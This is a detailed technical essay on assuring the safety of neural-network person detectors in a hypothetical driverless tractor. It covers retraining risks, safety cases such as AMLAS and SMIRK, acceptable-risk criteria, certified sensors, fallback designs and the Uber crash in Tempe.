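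Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one where the old one was right. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, this cut the rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the overall error almost unchanged. Flips are most likely when developers add classes, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025). A manufacturer makes this kind of change when it adds an insect class so that moths no longer stop the tractor. Ricci and colleagues' method reduced the rate from 9.2% to about 6% on a standard set of photographs.

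These percentages are far higher than a person detector's would be, because the networks were wrong about a large share of the photographs. But the same thing can happen at lower rates. Suppose the old detector misses 6 of 1,000 recorded people and the new one misses 5. If only 2 people are on both lists, the new detector finds 4 people the old one missed but misses 3 the old one found. A manufacturer that compares only the totals will not notice the 3 new misses.

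The old results don't carry over to the new network, but if the cameras haven't changed and the machine kept the original images, the developer can run every stored encounter through the new version and see whom it misses. This takes only computing time, and for a small manufacturer it is probably the best reason to store raw footage. Developers will want to train on the recorded misses, but any encounter they train on no longer counts as a test. Even a set they keep out of training loses value as a test if they repeatedly use it to choose between versions.

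The conservative Bayesian method can estimate how much of the old evidence survives. Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, which is the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old detector has just completed its 8,300 encounters without a miss, starting from 90% confidence. The formula then gives these requirements for the new version:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | New encounters needed without a miss |
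|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 2,400 |
| 95% | 9,100 |
| 80% | 21,900 |

At 95%, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version had met its design goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the claim that it is no worse than the old one. If there are equally good reasons for confidence in the new version itself, it is better to start again and ask for 8,300.

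Few manufacturers could justify 99% for a retrained network. At a miss rate of one in 10,000, replaying 10,000 recorded encounters would produce about one miss, too few to tell whether the new version is better or worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can reduce reliability without limit, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

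Some updates are much safer, such as lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing the network's weights. Every score that counted as a detection still does, so as long as the rest of the software handles the extra detections properly, the new version can't miss anyone the old one would have found. The existing evidence about misses still applies in full, and only false stops need to be measured again. A manufacturer could therefore make cautious changes to thresholds, speeds and zones fairly often, and retrain the network rarely.

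Under the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle for cars, manufacturers must review a retrained network's data, tests and safety argument again, but each manufacturer decides how much new evidence is enough. The EU Machinery Regulation is unlikely to determine the amount either, because its rules on "substantial modification" cover only unplanned changes, and a company that sells software updates has presumably planned them.

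A manufacturer can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. The new network first runs alongside the old one without controlling the brakes, and people review the cases where the two disagree. It then takes over on 20 tractors, and later on 200. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work that ties each stage of such a release to a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited period. Staging puts few people at risk while there is little evidence. But 20 tractors have only about 100 encounters a year, so the 20-tractor stage would reveal only a very bad update.

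### Monitoring and incident reports

Field monitoring finds false stops much more easily than misses. When Deere's 2022 tractor stopped, people looked at the images, so every false stop left a record. If the detector overlooks somebody who then steps aside, the tractor drives on and nobody checks the images. To find these misses, the manufacturer has to search footage from uneventful work, perhaps with a network too large and slow to run on the tractor, and have people check the results. The larger network helps only if it doesn't overlook the same people.

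Salako and Muhammad found that when logs record whether a vehicle's safety software failed but not how, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the tractor, four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four unnecessary stops or four people missed. Ideally, the log stores each decision with the software version, the sensor data and the conditions. Somebody also has to work out what the right decision was, which is difficult after a stop because a safe outcome doesn't prove that the stop was necessary.

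Crash reporting is more developed for roads than for fields. In 2021 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it began publishing the reports. These reports are an incomplete measure of safety because calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, and they don't include near misses. Ordinary crash statistics are incomplete too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that American figures omit 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

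Field machines have no comparable public record. California's accident reports don't separate driverless tractors from ordinary ones. Shutske proposed a pooled database of encounters and close calls, but it would depend on manufacturers' cooperation. Europe's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI is due to apply to machinery by August 2028, but it may not cover a frozen, built-in detector.

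## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

The manufacturer of the hypothetical tractor now has a risk assessment, hardware calculations, test reports and thousands of labelled images, but none of these shows by itself that the tractor is safe enough to sell. Even if the detector found the person or dummy in all of 60,000 staged encounters, the manufacturer would still have to explain in a written safety case why that result should hold for people who wander into a field.

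### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most one person in 20,000". The evidence is the record of the 60,000 encounters. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and here it would have to show that the staged people resembled real ones, that the encounters were independent, and that the software on sale is the version the team tested. If any of these points is wrong, the claim can be false even though the test record is accurate.

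*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) limits a safety case to a specific application and operating environment, so a case for tilling open wheat fields doesn't cover orchards.

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim, or "goal", has a box, and a strategy box explains how a claim is split into smaller ones. The smallest claims link to the evidence that supports them. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Since many cases have similar structures, engineers reuse patterns with blanks for the details. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

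### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. The stop-sign example described earlier follows this method. The developer fills in an argument pattern at the end of each stage, and may have to return to an earlier stage if a problem appears.

| Stage | What the developer has to show | Example for the invented tractor |
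|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which safety requirements the learned component must meet | It must report people in the hazard zone in time to stop |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets capture those requirements | At most one miss in 20,000 encounters, in all declared conditions |
| 3. Data | That the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Enough kneeling children, filmed from the tractor's own cameras |
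| 4. Training | That the choice of network and training method was sound | A log of why the team chose this network and threshold |
| 5. Verification | That the network meets its targets on data its developers never used | Tests on new farms with new volunteers |
| 6. Deployment | That it still meets them in the finished machine | Repeat tests on the tractor's own computer |

Unlike the training data, the data for stage 5 doesn't have to be balanced, and Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect it with an "adversarial mindset". Stage 6 matters because a small on-board computer may need a compressed network whose weights have fewer digits, and compression can change the network's results.

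Stage 6 also includes monitoring after release to check how well the network performs and whether the original requirements still make sense. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Using the system revealed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the design team hadn't listed.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input and assumes that the machine's safety requirements are correct. A manufacturer could therefore complete all six stages faultlessly even if the permitted miss rate were 100 times too high. Paterson and colleagues also leave open three questions that a tractor manufacturer would need to answer: how to define precise safety metrics, how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence stays valid over the machine's life.

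### A draft for the invented tractor

The top claim could be that the tractor, when tilling open fields at up to 15 km/h in its declared conditions, hits a person at most once per million hours. Five claims would support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A. One contact per million hours is acceptable | Risk assessment and consultation | The people most at risk may have had no say |
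| B. Someone enters the tractor's path at most once per 100 hours | Reviewed footage from tractors with drivers | People may walk up to a driverless tractor more often |
| **C. The detector misses at most one person in 20,000 (weakest link)** | 60,000 staged encounters without a miss | Staged people may be easier to detect than real ones |
| D. Other failures cause a contact in at most one encounter in 20,000 | Brake tests, hardware calculations, records of remote reviews | A reviewer may restart the tractor with someone in front of it |
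| E. The tractor stops working when it leaves its declared conditions | Tests in fog and dust | It may not recognise that conditions have changed |

The numbers in B, C and D add up to the limit in the top claim:

1/100 × (1/20,000 + 1/20,000) = 1/1,000,000

The invented detector falls far short of C at every threshold, so the manufacturer needs a much better detector to finish this case. Even then, C would remain the weakest part of the argument. If people turn up twice as often as B allows, the contact rate doubles, and the manufacturer will see the mistake in footage. If the detector misses nearly everyone in a posture that nobody thought to stage, C could be wrong by a much larger factor, and the manufacturer might not find out until the tractor hit somebody. Another 60,000 encounters of the same kind wouldn't help much, but different evidence would, such as paired trials with dummies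 and people, or a second sensor that works on another principle.

Even a rough draft like this can expose gaps in a design. Bell describes an earlier autonomous tractor with a lidar at the front, a bumper as a back-up and a stereo camera. It had blind spots beneath the forward sensors, at the sides and at the rear, so a claim that it detects people "around it" would have had no evidence for most of that area.

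### SMIRK, a published safety case

Outsiders can rarely read a real safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for a learned pedestrian detector, with its code and data. They believe it is the first complete, open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

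SMIRK's radar first looks for an object that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. The cage is mainly a second network that compresses and reconstructs the image, and it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. SMIRK brakes only if the cage accepts the image. Otherwise, the driver stays in control.

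The team deliberately chose easy operating conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

All the data came from the simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, which made 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cones and other shapes for which the car shouldn't brake. The team trained the network on three of the adult figures. Engineers who had not helped develop it then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom was in the training data. These were the results:

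| Requirement | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Few groups of five frames with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was under 13 cm.

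Without the cage, the network exceeded the limit on false detections. The cage removed 307 of them, enough to meet the limit, but it also added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. SMIRK still passed because the overall miss rate stayed well below 7%. The same result would be alarming for a farm machine, since many of the people near it wear work clothes. In about half of the original false detections, the network had found a child but drawn the box inaccurately, so braking would have been right.

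The written requirement behind the last row of the table allows two or more misses in at most 1% of the groups of five frames, but the team checked the result against a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its cage had a rate of 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but above the required 1%. Borg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it met every requirement.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pair of values. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all of them, but two ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before impact. Both runs passed because the test criterion required only that SMIRK start to brake.

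Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulator's backgrounds hardly varied, so the images contained few of the things the network might mistake for a person on a real road. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. SMIRK detected only 78% of people partly outside the picture, and the team switched off the cage's image check for objects closer than 10 m because it was unreliable at that range.

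A tractor manufacturer could reuse the structure of this case but would have to reverse one of its main decisions. The SMIRK team considered a missed pedestrian highly controllable, because the driver could still brake, and unnecessary braking almost uncontrollable, so it made the system do nothing when an image looked unfamiliar. A driverless tractor has nobody to take over, and stopping is usually harmless, so an unfamiliar image should make it stop. With that change, the cage's rejections of the construction worker would have protected him. The manufacturer would also have to remove the 10 m cut-off, because the tractor's hazard zone on dry, level ground extends only 10.7 m ahead.

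### A better detector or better warnings

Before there is a machine to test, a manufacturer can use a model to decide which protective measures deserve the money. Adam and colleagues did this for the strawberry robot with the ultraviolet lamp, using three linked state machines. A state machine is a list of situations with rules for moving between them:

- The person is out of range, more than 7 m away, between 3 and 7 m away, or within 3 m.
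- The robot is moving along a row, changing rows, or paused. It spends about ten times as long in rows as between them.
- The detection system has found nobody, or has found someone in one of the two outer zones, in which case the robot pauses.

A shared clock advances all three. The team then used PRISM to calculate how likely the person was to be within 3 m of the robot while it was changing rows, after different numbers of clock steps. PRISM calculates probabilities by working through every state the model can reach, instead of running random trials. The team counted anyone who got that close as injured, which is a cautious assumption.

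Adam and colleagues modelled better warnings and training as a lower chance that a person keeps approaching the robot. A "less aware" person has a 70% chance of taking each of the first two steps towards it and a 50% chance of taking the last, for a combined 24.5% chance of walking straight into the danger zone. For an "aware" person, the combined chance is 7.5%. Greater awareness therefore cuts the risk of a single direct approach to about a third, a much smaller reduction than the tenfold one from even the average detector. Awareness alone didn't reduce the risk to a level the team considered acceptable.

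The model's probabilities are assumed, so it can't show how well a real horn or sign works. It also defines a "deliberate" person as someone whom warnings don't affect. A curious three-year-old is a real example, and a better detector can protect that child.

### Three ways to define "acceptable"

Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the acceptable risk from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from the views of people who know the setting. They also point out that society has often left such judgements to a responsible person on the spot. A tractor driver makes one when slowing down beside a hedge because children live behind it. When a network replaces the driver, the designers have to make these judgements in advance for everywhere the machine will work.

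British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a Court of Appeal judgment in 1949, an employer may leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If 1,000 of the tractors worked for ten years and hit people at exactly the tolerated rate, there would be five contacts. If all five were fatal, a radar that halved the number of contacts would prevent 2.5 deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value British government appraisals use, this is worth £5,000 per tractor. The manufacturer would have to fit a £3,000 radar even though the tractor already met its target. It would probably have to fit an £8,000 one too, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly.

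ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every available sensor were poor, a manufacturer could fit the best one and truthfully claim to have done everything practicable. The same weakness affects the EU Machinery Regulation's rule that machinery must come as close to an objective as the state of the art allows.

A fixed ceiling prevents this, but the same tractor and detector could meet it on one farm and exceed it on another, depending on who encounters the tractor and how often. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the annual risk of death should not exceed one in 1,000 for a worker or one in 10,000 for a member of the public. At one contact per million hours, a tractor that works 500 hours a year has a one in 2,000 chance of hitting someone that year. If five different people each encounter it once a year, each bears a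 risk of one in 10,000. If all five encounters involve the farmer's daughter, her risk is one in 2,000, five times the limit for the public.

The third criterion is that the machine should do no worse than a human operator. Paterson and colleagues suggest using a "careful and competent human driver" as the benchmark for how many stop signs a car may miss. Such a criterion is easy to explain to the public, but nobody seems to have measured how often tractor drivers overlook people. The choice of driver also matters, because an average that includes people in their fourteenth hour of harvest is easier to beat than the performance of a rested professional. A fair comparison would also give the driver the best detection aid on the market, because the farmer could buy that instead of an autonomous machine.

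The manufacturer of the hypothetical tractor would do best to set a ceiling on the risk to the most exposed person and then apply ALARP below it, which is broadly how the Health and Safety Executive combines the two. The comparison with a driver can be a further check once the data are available.

### What warnings and instructions can carry

Because no sensor is perfect, ISO's obstacle-protection standard says it is especially important for both the manufacturer and the operator to know a sensor's limits. The standard has a clause on information for use, and its scope includes guidance on what manufacturers should tell users about safe working practices and residual risks. The invented tractor's manual would have to explain, for example, that the detector is less reliable at detecting a person lying down in dust.

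An instruction reduces risk only if the person who receives it can follow it. A farmer can walk round the tractor before starting it and keep the trailer below a stated weight. A farmer who is asleep at home can't stop work when the dust gets thick, so the tractor has to detect dust itself. A farmer can only partly follow the instruction "Keep everyone out of the field", because they can lock a gate but can't watch a footpath all day.

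Signs at the gate are harder to account for because they change who enters the field as well as how many people do. The people who still come in are those who ignore signs or can't read them, including young children, who are harder to detect than adult walkers and less able to get out of the way. If signs halve the number of encounters, the contact rate may therefore fall by less than half, so the manufacturer can't assume that twice as many misses per encounter would be acceptable. It would have to measure both the number of encounters and the mix of people with the signs already in place.

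If an instruction fails to prevent an accident, the injury falls on the walker or child, who never saw the manual and gains nothing from the tractor. The farmer may get much of the blame for not following the instruction, while the manufacturer has saved the price of a better sensor. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, limits this shift of responsibility. According to its recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The safety case should follow the same rule and rely on instructions only for risks that the farmer controls. The machine itself has to control the risk to strangers in the field.

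### Confirmation bias

Someone who sets out to show that a tractor is safe tends to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous results favourably. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe, and that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

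The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed not long before, should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A manufacturer with thousands of accident-free tractor hours could easily make the same assumption.

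Defenders of safety cases answer first that someone independent should challenge each case. This helps only if the assessor has the time, access and motive to find faults. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, who approved work without reading the reports. SMIRK had outside reviewers and a separate test team, and the discrepancy between 1% and 3% was still published. The tractor's assessor should be able to run the detector on images the manufacturer has never seen, and should earn the same fee whether or not the tractor passes. Publishing the case also lets outsiders look for faults, and anyone can find SMIRK's discrepancy by comparing two pages.

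A second answer is to write the doubts into the case. In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask engineers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then to refute each one or accept openly that it remains. For claim C, one defeater is that the detector has learned to recognise the dummies' stiff arms. This method comes close to what Leveson wanted, because it gives somebody the job of proving the claim wrong, but it works less well against defeaters nobody has thought of.

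The authors can also state how confident they are. If they are 95% sure of each of the tractor's five claims, and the doubts are independent, they can be only 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). That is much lower than a reader might guess from seeing five well-supported claims. However, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments in 2017 and found that they can give implausible results. The 95% is also open to the same bias as the rest of the case, unless it comes from a statistical test such as the one behind claim C. Even that test covers only staged encounters, and someone still has to judge how confident to be that they represent real ones.

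## Designing the fallback for when detection fails

The weakest claim in the hypothetical tractor's safety case is that the detector misses at most one person in 20,000. The manufacturer can rely less on this claim by designing a fallback, which is what the machine does when detection fails, degrades or leaves its operating conditions. Every fallback needs a trigger, and a blocked lens is fairly easy to notice. But when the network misses someone in a clear image, its output looks the same as it does for an empty field, so that output can't trigger the fallback. Measures that don't involve the network therefore protect that person best.

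### Keeping people out

A fence with a locked gate works without detecting people, and a switch on the gate can stop the tractor when somebody opens it. If a fence cuts encounters from one per 100 hours to one per 10,000, the permitted miss rate rises from one in 20,000 to one in 200. The invented detector would then pass at a threshold of 0.3, provided the people who still get in are no harder to detect. But a square field of 20 hectares needs 1.8 km of fence, and the gate switch won't react to a child who climbs over or a worker who was already inside. An earlier autonomous tractor depended on keeping the public out, which Bell doubted would be reasonable in some orchards, especially during harvest.

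The third part of ISO 18497 deals with "autonomous operating zones". According to BSI, it covers systems that keep the machine inside the zone's boundary, but not the zone itself. A manufacturer can therefore follow it without anyone keeping people out of the zone.

In a 2022 draft of that part, ISO distinguished systems that perceive a boundary, such as a camera looking for a hedge, from other systems, such as virtual fences, fixed paths and buried wires. A virtual fence fails if reflected satellite signals shift the machine's calculated position. With a position error of 2 m and a stopping distance of 6.2 m, the hypothetical tractor would have to begin stopping at least 8.2 m inside the real edge. A camera can miss a boundary for most of the reasons it can miss a person, and it can also miss one that is a hole in the ground. If the boundary system and the person detector share cameras,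 mud on one lens can disable both.

### A second channel without a neural network

Suppose the tractor has two detection channels and stops if either one reports somebody. If each misses one person in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in one encounter out of 10,000:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as thick dust. Those occur in one encounter out of 1,000, and the remaining misses coincide only by chance:

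0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or about one in 900

Dust impairs both channels, which makes the pair's miss rate eleven times worse. Improving either channel in clear air would hardly lower that rate, because misses in dust alone amount to one in 1,000.

At a threshold of 0.5, the invented network misses 6 people per 1,000. To reduce that to one in 20,000, the second channel has to find 119 of every 120 people the network misses. This is harder than finding 119 of 120 people in general, because those the network misses are more likely to be small, half hidden or covered in dust. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the second channel on about 360 people the network missed, and it would have to find all of them.

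The two channels should therefore have different weaknesses. Bell criticised an earlier orchard tractor because every channel used the same nodding lidar, so one fault could disable the system. His own proposal combined lidar and cameras and varied the algorithms, processors and software frameworks. Using different frameworks protects against a bug in one of them, but not against dust or a posture missing from both networks' training data. Radar complements a camera better because it works through dust, and it may also detect people behind leaves.

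A channel is much easier to analyse when it has no learned part, as Bell's detector for high-visibility vests shows. The lidar grades each echo from 0 to 255, and only retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, score above 100. The robot slows down if such an echo comes from within a set volume around it, and makes an emergency stop if the echo comes from within a smaller volume. This rule is simple enough to run on a microcontroller. In the first trials, people walked up to the parked robot in vests or threw vests at it while it moved, and it stopped all 50 times.

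Bell could also calculate the range in advance. The reflective strips are about 5 cm wide and the laser beams are 0.8° apart, so a strip facing the lidar is sure to reflect at least half a beam up to this distance:

0.05 ÷ (2 × tan 0.4°) ≈ 3.6 m

The measured detection rate dropped beyond about that distance, as the formula predicted. Nobody can write such a formula for a neural network. A range of 3.6 m was more than enough for a robot that stops within 1.4 m, but the hypothetical tractor needs a range of 9.7 m, which would require strips 14 cm wide or beams less than 0.3° apart.

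Bell suggested comparing channels to catch people whose vest is missing or covered. If another channel finds a person within 4 m and the vest detector finds no vest, somebody is probably breaking the vest rule, and the robot should stop.

A pressure-sensitive bumper is simpler still, but even a bumper half a metre deep, with brakes that took hold within 0.1 seconds, would stop the tractor in time only at speeds up to about 5 km/h on dry, level ground. It also doesn't protect someone beside the tractor in the path of a wide implement.

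### Outdoor sensors with certificates in 2026

Several outdoor sensors that don't use machine learning hold safety certificates. The German manufacturer SICK makes a laser scanner (*outdoorScan3*) and a radar (*safeRS3*). According to TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use*, the scanner was the first to be certified for outdoor use under IEC TS 62998, a specification for sensors that protect people. Inxpect's *SBV System Series* (2021) describes another certified radar. Certified ultrasonic sensors include one described in Pepperl+Fuchs' *Ultrasonic Sensor System USi®-safety in Accordance with Category 3 PL d* and one from the Norwegian firm Sonair, covered by exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026).

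Cameras with learned person detection have passed the German test GS-BAU-71. LUIS announced a certificate for its camera in March 2025, and Brigade Electronics' *GS-BAU-71* lists kits that have also passed.

| Sensor | Certificate | Use and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SICK laser scanner | Level d | Stops a machine for people within 4 m, on industrial sites |
| SICK radar | Level d | Stops a machine for people within 9 m, in dust and from −30 to 60 °C |
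| Inxpect radar | Level d | Stops a machine when somebody enters, and prevents restarting |
| Pepperl+Fuchs ultrasound | Level d | Offered for dusty and outdoor areas |
| Sonair ultrasound | Level d | Certificate names no outdoor conditions |
| LUIS learned camera | GS-BAU-71 | Warns an operator, tested in clear air on a parked machine |

None of these sensors reaches level e, the working assumption for the tractor. The level also covers only faults, so it doesn't measure how often a sensor overlooks people. For Sonair's sensor, exida gives 1.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours, calculated from hardware failure rates.

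Few farms meet the conditions of the laser scanner's certificate. SICK's manual, *outdoorScan3* (2023), limits the scanner to industrial areas that are closed to the public and that only briefed adults enter. For any other use, the machine's manufacturer must analyse and validate the safety function, taking account of standards such as ISO 25119. This would apply to a field with a footpath or one next to a family's house.

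The scanner's protective range is also short. At 4 m, it would limit the invented tractor to 6 km/h on dry, level ground. The scanner has a 40 m warning field as well, but SICK forbids using it for safety functions, so the tractor couldn't work at 15 km/h and rely on that field to slow it down in time.

Rough ground also causes trouble because the scanner measures in a single flat plane. If the scanner is mounted 20 cm above the soil, a 3° dip of the tractor's nose makes the beam hit the ground less than 4 m ahead and causes a false stop. A 3° rise puts the beam 41 cm high at 4 m, where it may pass over somebody lying down.

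Bad weather mostly makes the scanner stop the machine too often. SICK warns that rain, fog, insects and leaves can trigger a stop when nobody is there. In rain of up to 10 mm an hour, or fog with at least 50 m of visibility, SICK expects the scanner to be available 99% of the time with suitable settings, or all but 12 minutes of a 20-hour day. Above 30 mm an hour, the scanner switches to a safe off state until the rain stops, according to SICK's *How the outdoorScan3 handles rain*. A neural network in the same rain might fail to detect a person and treat the field as empty.

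DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), which took effect after LUIS received its certificate, sets the rules for the camera test. An adult between 1.5 and 1.9 m tall stands or kneels at 20 or more positions, and stands at ten or more others with about a third of the body covered. Testers try each position with and without high-visibility clothing, and the camera must give a warning every time. That makes at least 60 trials, so a camera could pass and still miss one person in 20. The test does not cover heavy rain, dust, fog, smoke or people lying down.

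The same test includes a cylinder that the camera must not report as a person, even when the cylinder is in high-visibility colours. This makes sense when there is a driver, who would soon ignore a camera that beeped at every bollard, but a driverless tractor should stop for bollards too. No learned detector appears to have been certified yet to stop a driverless machine outdoors. A manufacturer can buy a certified sensor with a short range or a learned camera certified only to warn, and has to make its own case for anything more.

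### Slowing down in poor visibility

If dust halves the distance at which the detector finds people, the tractor can drive more slowly so that it still stops in time. These are the highest speeds for the invented tractor, with the same reaction time, braking and walking speed as before:

| Reliable detection distance | Top speed, dry and level | Top speed, wet 10% downhill slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 15.4 km/h | 5.6 km/h |
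| 6 m | 9.6 km/h | 3.4 km/h |
| 4 m | 6.1 km/h | 2.1 km/h |
| 2 m | 1.8 km/h | 0.6 km/h |

Driverless industrial vehicles can already slow down in heavy rain or snow instead of stopping. SICK's *AGV Dynamic Weather Assist* does this by switching the laser scanner to a different protective field.

A tractor that relies on cameras must first measure how far they can see. The network's confidence scores are a poor guide because they can stay high for the things it still recognises. A separate visibility sensor, or a lidar that loses its more distant echoes, would be a better trigger for the fallback. The manufacturer then has to test how far away the detector finds people at each level of visibility. If that distance is overestimated, the tractor will drive too fast for the range at which it can detect people.

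Slowing down also gives people more time to get away and, as Bell noted, gives the safety system more processing cycles before the machine reaches them. But it doesn't save someone the network can't recognise at any distance.

### Checking the camera's own view

Ingibergsson and colleagues set a simple threshold for each of their two camera self-checks. More than a tenth of the possible brightness levels had to appear in the picture, and the software had to find more than 900 three-dimensional points where the marker stood. If either check failed, the software reported an error and refused to analyse the images. On a robot, the same error could also have triggered a stop and a call to an operator.

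A partly covered lens probably got past both checks because the clear part still contained the marker and enough levels of brightness. This gap is serious because a patch of mud can hide a person while the rest of the picture stays clear. A better check would divide the picture into small areas. Mud stays in the same place in the picture while the ground moves past, so an area that hasn't changed over 20 m of driving is probably dirty. This check would still be unreliable for clear sky and in darkness.

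A marker on the tractor's bonnet can reveal a misaligned camera, because the marker will appear in the wrong place in the image. If one camera of a stereo pair fails, the system loses its distance measurements. For this case, Bell used a network that marks people and drivable ground in a single image and reports a hazard where the two areas meet. It found 201 of 215 people who were on the drivable ground and raised four false alarms. That is useful for bringing a damaged robot to a halt, but the network misses about one person in 15, which is far too many for normal work.

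A safety cage like SMIRK's, set to stop the tractor when an image differs too much from the training data, would also stop it for harmless but unfamiliar sights such as a flock of gulls. And it cannot detect when the network has overlooked a person half hidden by stubble in an image that resembles the training data.

### Remote supervisors

A remote supervisor depends on the detector more than any other fallback does. Nobody can watch dozens of tractors continuously, so the supervisor usually looks only after a tractor has stopped or sent an alert. If the detector misses a person entirely, the supervisor won't see the camera image.

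Live video wouldn't solve this. With one second of transmission delay and 1.5 seconds for a person to react, the hypothetical tractor at 15 km/h travels more than 10 m, farther than the length of its hazard zone, before it receives the command to stop.

Supervisors are more useful for deciding whether to restart, though the work makes mistakes more likely. At a threshold of 0.5, the tractor has 15 false stops and about one encounter with a person per 100 hours. A supervisor will therefore find no one in about 15 of every 16 stops and may start to assume that no one is there. Deere's requirement that several reviewers agree helps reduce this risk. The manufacturer could also mix old pictures of hidden people into the review queue and measure how often reviewers miss them.

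The radio link will sometimes fail. If the tractor's own sensors trigger its stops, it can keep working through a short loss of signal, but it should never restart after a protective stop unless the link is working or someone is present.

### False stops and the crash in Tempe

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 720,000 in a 20-hour day. If one frame in 100,000 contains a false alarm, and each alarm stops the tractor, it will make about seven false stops a day, enough to be a nuisance. Bell's vest detector had no false alarms in more than 20,000 frames, but at ten frames a second that is little more than half an hour of driving. That result is compatible with about 100 false stops a day.

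A false stop is more disruptive when the farmer has to drive out to the tractor than when someone can review it remotely. Seven remote reviews of 23 seconds each take less than three minutes. If the farmer has to drive out each time and needs 20 minutes, the tractor loses two hours and 20 minutes, and some of those trips will probably be in the middle of the night.

This puts pressure on the manufacturer to raise the detection threshold. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 would spare the owner of the hypothetical tractor 55 false stops in a year of 500 hours, but add nine misses per 1,000 encounters. With five encounters a year, that is one extra miss per tractor every 22 years, which hardly any owner would notice. The manufacturer will hear about false stops every day but about few of the misses, even though 1,000 tractors would have 45 extra misses a year.

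Requiring both channels to detect a person before the tractor stops would also remove many false stops, but the tractor would fail to stop for more people than it would with one channel. If each channel independently misses one person in 100, the tractor fails to stop for about one person in 50, compared with one in 10,000 when either channel can stop it.

Uber tried to limit false alarms by delaying braking. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

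With 1.2 seconds left, the software did identify an imminent collision. Uber had programmed it to suppress emergency braking for one second, to prevent false alarms from causing violent and needless manoeuvres. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The fallback was the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

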